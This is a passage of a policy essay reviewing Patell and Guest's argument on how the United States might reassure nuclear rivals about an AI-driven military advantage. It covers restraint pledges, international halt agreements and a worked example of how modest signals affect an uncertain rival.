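One objection is that no AI could give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. An attacker would have to destroy or block almost every weapon that could hit back. If a rival had 300 nuclear warheads and the attacker stopped 99% of them, three would still reach their targets. Patell and Guest accept that such an advantage may be impossible, and cite researchers who consider it unlikely. Their argument requires only that a rival fear such an advantage. If the fear is mistaken, the United States might do better to explain why its rivals' nuclear forces would survive than to promise not to attack them, though this would be hard to do without discussing its own military weaknesses.

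Critics may also call restraint a needless concession. Patell and Guest reply that it is meant to spare the United States a war, and that American leaders sometimes chose stability over the ability to win a nuclear war against the Soviet Union. This reply is convincing if the danger of war is real, but if no rival would have attacked, the United States would give up some freedom of action for nothing. Strong ways for the United States to bind itself could also encourage rivals to demand more, and Patell and Guest leave open how to limit commitments to reasonable demands such as respect for sovereignty.

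The most important alternative to promising restraint is to avoid gaining the advantage. Countries could share AI or keep their abilities roughly equal, so that each could defend itself without trusting the leader's intentions. However, sharing would give more governments dangerous abilities that nobody could later take away.

Countries could instead agree not to build such systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes enforcing a halt by tracking chips, interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers. According to the paper, whistleblowers would probably come forward because governments would sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. The paper also acknowledges that a state could probably defeat the security of current chips.

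A halt would reassure a rival more than a promise of restraint, because neither side would have an advantage to misuse. Either arrangement depends on finding hidden data centres. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when countries would choose a halt out of self-interest. In some conditions, both countries prefer stopping to racing, but each fears that the other will keep going and win, so better verification could make a halt possible. In other conditions, each country fears its rival's victory more than a shared catastrophe and would race even with perfect verification.

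### Why modest signals work better on an uncertain rival

A rival has reason to attack only if it believes that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it to trample others. Suppose again that the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled. It attacks if it thinks the overall chance of being trampled is above 20%. The United States then sends a modest signal, such as a new law on war powers, that a restrained government would be twice as likely to send as an aggressive one.

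| The rival's estimate | Fearful and nearly certain rival | Uncertain rival |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive advantage is possible | 100% | 60% |
| The United States will get it | 100% | 70% |
| The United States would trample others: before signal | 90% | 60% |
| The United States would trample others: after signal | 82% | 43% |
| Overall chance of being trampled: before signal | 90% | 25% |
| Overall chance of being trampled: after signal | 82% | 18% |

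The same signal prevents an attack by an uncertain rival and makes almost no difference to one that expects the worst. Patell and Guest consider uncertainty the more realistic case, so they think a collection of modest measures could be worthwhile even though none would satisfy a rival that expected the worst. A rival that expects to catch up in a few years also needs reassurance only until then.

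A more damaging war has a similar effect. If the rival expects an attack to start a nuclear war in which it would lose 80, it will attack only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 80%. The uncertain rival would then hold back even without a signal.

A signal can also backfire. If the new law convinces the uncertain rival that American officials expect to have extraordinary weapons soon, the rival might put the chance of the United States getting the advantage at 85% instead of 70%. The overall chance would rise from 18% to 22%, and the rival would attack. The United States could reduce this danger by adopting rules that cover all uses of force, since a rule written only for AI weapons suggests that the country expects to have them.

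Rivals may become less uncertain as AI improves, so the United States has reason to signal restraint early. Early signals will lose some value as leaders change, so later governments would have to renew them. But a government that waits until its lead is obvious may face a rival that would attack despite the signal.
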